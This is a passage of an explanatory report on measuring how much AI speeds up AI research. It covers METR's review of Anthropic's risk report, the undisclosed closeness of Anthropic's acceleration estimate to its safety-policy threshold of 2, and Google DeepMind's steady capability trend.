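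Such a risk is plausible, but it means readers have to take the 80% in particular on trust. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also warned that criticizing redactions could cost it access to companies in future. The job offer and the need for access could both make METR more lenient towards Anthropic, but its published findings were less favorable to the company than Anthropic's own public account.

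Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant gain in research speed from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR saw a private version in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public report did not disclose how close the estimate was to the threshold of 2.

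The factor of 2 matters because it is the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its policy. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones.

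### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant acceleration in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment.

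The two companies used different indexes, and outsiders examined only Anthropic's data, so the results are hard to compare directly. But they show that a company's AI can write most of its code without any visible change in how fast its models improve. Anthropic may have given AI more of the research itself, or other causes may explain more of its acceleration than METR thinks.

A steady trend doesn't prove that AI made no difference. If improvements become harder to find, as Cotra argues, AI may have kept progress at Google DeepMind steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. He gave a judgment rather than a new measurement, so the interview doesn't show whether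 the pace changed after October or the company reinterpreted the same trend.
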